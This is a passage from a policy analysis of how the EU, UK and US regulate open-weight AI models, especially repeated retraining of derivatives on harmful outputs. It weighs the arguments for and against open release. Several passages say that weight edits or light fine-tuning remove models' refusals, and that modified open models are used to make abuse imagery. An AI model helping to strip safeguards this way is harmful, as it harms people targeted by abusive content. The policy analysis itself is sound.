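For models with systemic risk, the count also includes the computing used to generate private synthetic data, including discarded outputs. Suppose a program writes 1,000 candidates for each of the 130,000 toxic documents it keeps. Generating a token takes about a third as much computing as training on one, so generating the discarded drafts would use far more computing than the training. The total would equal the computing needed to train on about 22 billion tokens, or roughly 1/550 of the threshold for a model trained on 36 trillion tokens. If the person kept the loop running by publishing the documents, the computing used to write them wouldn't count, because the Commission considers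 public synthetic data hard to distinguish from other public data.

Editing a model's weights directly can remove refusals with almost no training. Computing power is therefore a poor guide to whether a model has lost its safeguards, although it is a reasonable guide to how much the model has learned. The Commission calls the computing-power threshold "indicative", which leaves it some room to treat a dangerous edit as significant even if the edit used little computing power. It acknowledges that few modifications currently reach the threshold, and it may change its approach.

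A modifier who did become a provider would have to document only the modification, including a summary of the new training data. That summary could help expose a loop by showing that a derivative was trained on another model's output, which current records rarely show.

These rules mostly don't apply to hosts, because a developer who uploads a model to someone else's repository is the provider. The Act also applies only to models supplied in the course of commercial activity, which may exclude hobbyists who share derivatives for free.

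The European Commission's enforcement powers began on August 2, 2026. It can request information, evaluate a model, order a recall, or fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A recall wouldn't reach copies people had already downloaded. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests on August 24. Providers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance.

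The AI Act also requires providers to ensure that generated text, images, audio and video carry a machine-readable mark (European Audiovisual Observatory, 2026). These marks could help careful developers select training data without accidentally including model outputs, though they have the same weakness on open models as other watermarks.

### Rules about what a model is for

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amends the AI Act to ban AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban took effect on December 2, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026).

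Suppliers may not offer a system intended to generate such material. They also may not offer a general system that foreseeably and reproducibly generates it, unless the system has reasonable safeguards, which could include cleaning the training data and training the model to refuse. Users may not use any system to generate it, even one that is otherwise lawful.

The regulation's explanatory text makes some allowance for open releases. Safeguards should withstand foreseeable attempts to bypass them "without significant technical modification", and any later fixes should be reasonable given how the developer distributed the system. Retraining a model on abusive images would probably count as a significant modification, so the original developer might not be responsible for the result. The person who retrained and shared the model could be responsible. However, the ban covers AI systems, and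 it is less certain that it covers a file of weights on its own.

The UK government's 2025 Crime and Policing Bill included an offence of making, adapting, possessing, supplying or offering to supply a tool designed to create child sexual abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years in prison. The bill is now the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, but the offence may not be in force yet, because ministers often bring parts of an Act into effect later. The Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators*, published in October 2026, gives police guidance on separate new offences for tools that create fake intimate images.

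The UK offence suits repeated retraining on harmful outputs better than a computing threshold does. It can apply as soon as someone trains a model to generate abuse images, however little computing that takes, and again when someone supplies the model. The training images can be photographs or generated, and the number of earlier model generations doesn't matter. General image models remain lawful because nobody made or adapted them for abuse. But prosecutors may find it hard to prove the purpose of a model with several uses, especially if its maker avoids incriminating descriptions.

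Applying the same approach to toxic text would be much harder, because most of it is legal. A ban on models designed to write abuse would need a workable definition of abuse and an exception for researchers.

### California's two bills

In July 2024, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, published a report on powerful models with widely available weights. The agency found too little evidence to justify restricting them at that time, but didn't rule out restrictions later. It recommended that the government collect evidence, assess it and prepare to act if the risks grew. The recommendations weren't binding. A monitoring programme would help with repeated retraining on harmful outputs only if it tested successive derivatives and recorded where their training data came from.

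California's legislature passed a stricter measure, SB 1047, the following month. The bill covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train and cost over $100 million to train. It would have required their developers to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

SB 1047 extended this duty to harm from derivatives. The original developer remained responsible for a fine-tuned copy unless the modifier used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, costing more than $10 million. The EU's guidelines also exempt most modifiers, but SB 1047 was more explicit about who would be responsible for what they made.

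That would have been a heavy burden for developers of open models, who can't supervise the copies. The bill partly allowed for this by requiring a way to shut down only those models under the developer's control. A cautious developer might not have published the model at all, which would have prevented any retraining loop based on it.

SB 1047 would have done little about the repeated retraining of open-weight models on harmful outputs, because toxic text is far less severe than the "critical harms" the bill addressed and most uncensored derivatives come from models much smaller than those it covered. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, partly because it targeted the largest and most expensive models when smaller ones could be just as dangerous.

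Newsom signed a narrower bill, SB 53, a year later. It also applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, whether open or closed. Their developers must publish information about each new model and report critical safety incidents to the state. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

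SB 53 drops the earlier bill's broad responsibility for derivatives. The computing that a developer uses for later fine-tuning counts toward frontier status, but someone who downloads a huge model and trains it briefly doesn't become a frontier developer. The bill's incident reports could reveal a catastrophic misuse of a derivative, but wouldn't reveal a gradual rise in toxicity.

### Federal policy in late 2026

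An executive order of June 2, 2026 set up voluntary government reviews of advanced AI models before release. Xinhua's account, *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) ("White House AI review excludes US open-weight models"), says the government can get access up to 30 days in advance.

The White House's plan to vet AI models exempts open ones, according to three people who spoke anonymously to POLITICO (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*). Xinhua similarly reports that the review covers only closed American models with state-of-the-art cyber abilities, though open models could face it later if their abilities jumped. The White House didn't intend to publish the details.

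This exemption seems misplaced if the aim is to catch dangers before an irreversible release. It makes more sense if open models remain less capable than closed ones, since reviewers will usually have seen the same abilities in a closed model first. Either way, a review of cyber abilities wouldn't measure toxicity or the effects of repeated retraining.

Export controls are similarly limited once weights are published. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) describes a Commerce Department directive of June 12 that required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to two of its closed models. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models worldwide. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) reports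 that both models returned on July 1. No developer could have withdrawn an open model this way. Khawam argues that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints, but that they can't restore control over published weights.

President Trump and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29. The law firm Arnold & Porter describes it as a set of voluntary commitments in *What's In A Name?* (November 2026). In December, Reuters reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month (*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). Several of these companies have released open weights. An auditor could usefully check whether the companies test retrained versions of their models before release, but people who modify the models afterwards have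 made no such commitments.

The US hasn't banned Chinese open-weight models. Their developers have been accused of copying American models, but Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action*, reports that by mid-October the government had not responded by putting them on the Entity List, which restricts exports to named foreign organisations. The response has instead included procurement bans, support for American open models and technical defences by companies.

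Procurement bans can keep Chinese models out of government offices, but they don't stop a hobbyist from altering Qwen. The technical defences are more relevant to the retraining loop because they make it harder to train one model on another's output. Anthropic, for example, has restricted changes to conversation history to prevent people from extracting Claude's reasoning. But a company can protect only models that run on its own servers, and the loop uses output from altered models that anyone can run.

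### The case for restricting release

The case for restriction is that developers can't undo a release and that open models are not far behind closed ones. A government can delay a release and allow it later, but it can't reverse a release if the model proves dangerous. This gives some reason for caution even when serious harm seems unlikely.

In November 2025, Bengio and colleagues estimated that open-weight models were less than a year behind the best closed models. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) cites a July 2026 estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute of four to seven months for cyber abilities. If that gap holds, society has only a few months to prepare after the first closed model gains a dangerous ability before an open one does. The estimate doesn't measure how quickly harmful behaviour spreads through derivatives, and models far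 below the state of the art can produce abusive text.

The evidence of harm is firmer for image generation. Bengio and colleagues report that modified open models have become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material. Restricting the original releases could have slowed this, but a rule aimed at the versions adapted for abuse would interfere less with other users.

### The case for keeping weights open

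Open models let outsiders inspect, test and reproduce AI research. Most experiments on repeated retraining depended on them, so restrictions could make it harder to find out whether such retraining is dangerous. Open models also give small companies an alternative to buying access from a few large ones.

Competition with China strengthens this argument for many American companies. Chow (2026), in *Nvidia, Palantir, Meta warn about ‘premature restrictions’ of open-weight models*, reports on an open letter warning that restrictions could drive more users to Chinese AI. The companies have a commercial interest in the outcome, but their point is sound. If only the US stopped new releases, people could still download and alter Chinese models, so the restriction would do little to interrupt the retraining loop.

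Gladstein (2026), in *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom*, argues for open-weight models on grounds of privacy and political freedom. A dissident who plans a protest with a commercial chatbot sends those plans to a company, where a government might demand them or a spy might steal them. A model on the dissident's own computer avoids this, and it doesn't require a credit card from a bank the company accepts. Gladstein has helped train activists through the Human Rights Foundation, and describes apps they have built for prisoners' families and for communicating when the internet is down.

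These benefits are substantial, though the evidence for them is mostly personal experience rather than systematic study. Gladstein acknowledges that models small enough for a phone aren't powerful enough to run the personal agents activists need. Running a model locally doesn't remove every danger, since police can seize a laptop. The argument supports access to capable private models, but it has much less bearing on whether a site should host a model trained to write racial abuse.

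### What do open weights add to existing risks?

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, argue that policymakers should consider marginal risk:

marginal risk = expected harm with the open model − expected harm without it

The second term includes what people could already do with closed models, older open models, search engines and ordinary software. To estimate the difference, researchers need to identify a specific threat, examine existing risks and defences, and assess how easily society could defend against any new risks the model adds. Kapoor and colleagues found that researchers in most earlier studies of misuse hadn't done enough of this analysis to establish the marginal risk. They saw a stronger case for added risk in sexual deepfakes, because open image models had made them easier to create.

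This approach has the same weakness as OpenAI's comparison of gpt-oss with rival open models, because the baseline rises with every release. Regulators could also measure risk against a baseline from a fixed date or an absolute limit. The definitions of catastrophic harm in SB 1047 and SB 53 set absolute limits, but these are far too high to cover abusive language.

The marginal risk from repeated retraining depends on which model people are adding. Another chatbot without refusals adds little risk, because thousands already exist and training on ten examples can produce one. A much better image generator may add a lot, even if nobody trains a second generation. A model that had become more abusive over several generations would add risk only if it let people cause harm that they couldn't already cause with a first-generation model.

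A general restriction on open weights is hard to justify solely by the risk that retraining on harmful outputs compounds the harm. It would burden every user, and there is little evidence that toxicity compounds. The case is stronger if the restriction would also prevent serious cyber or biological harm, but those risks would have to be large enough to warrant it.

Other proposals would encourage open releases. Hedlin wants the US to make safer open-weight models a national priority. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes a safe harbour, or legal protection, for open weights. Legislators could reserve that protection for developers who test retrained versions of their models and publish the results. They could also offer it to people who modify models and record which model generated their training data. Because the protection would be optional,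 these conditions would not stop someone who wanted an abusive model.
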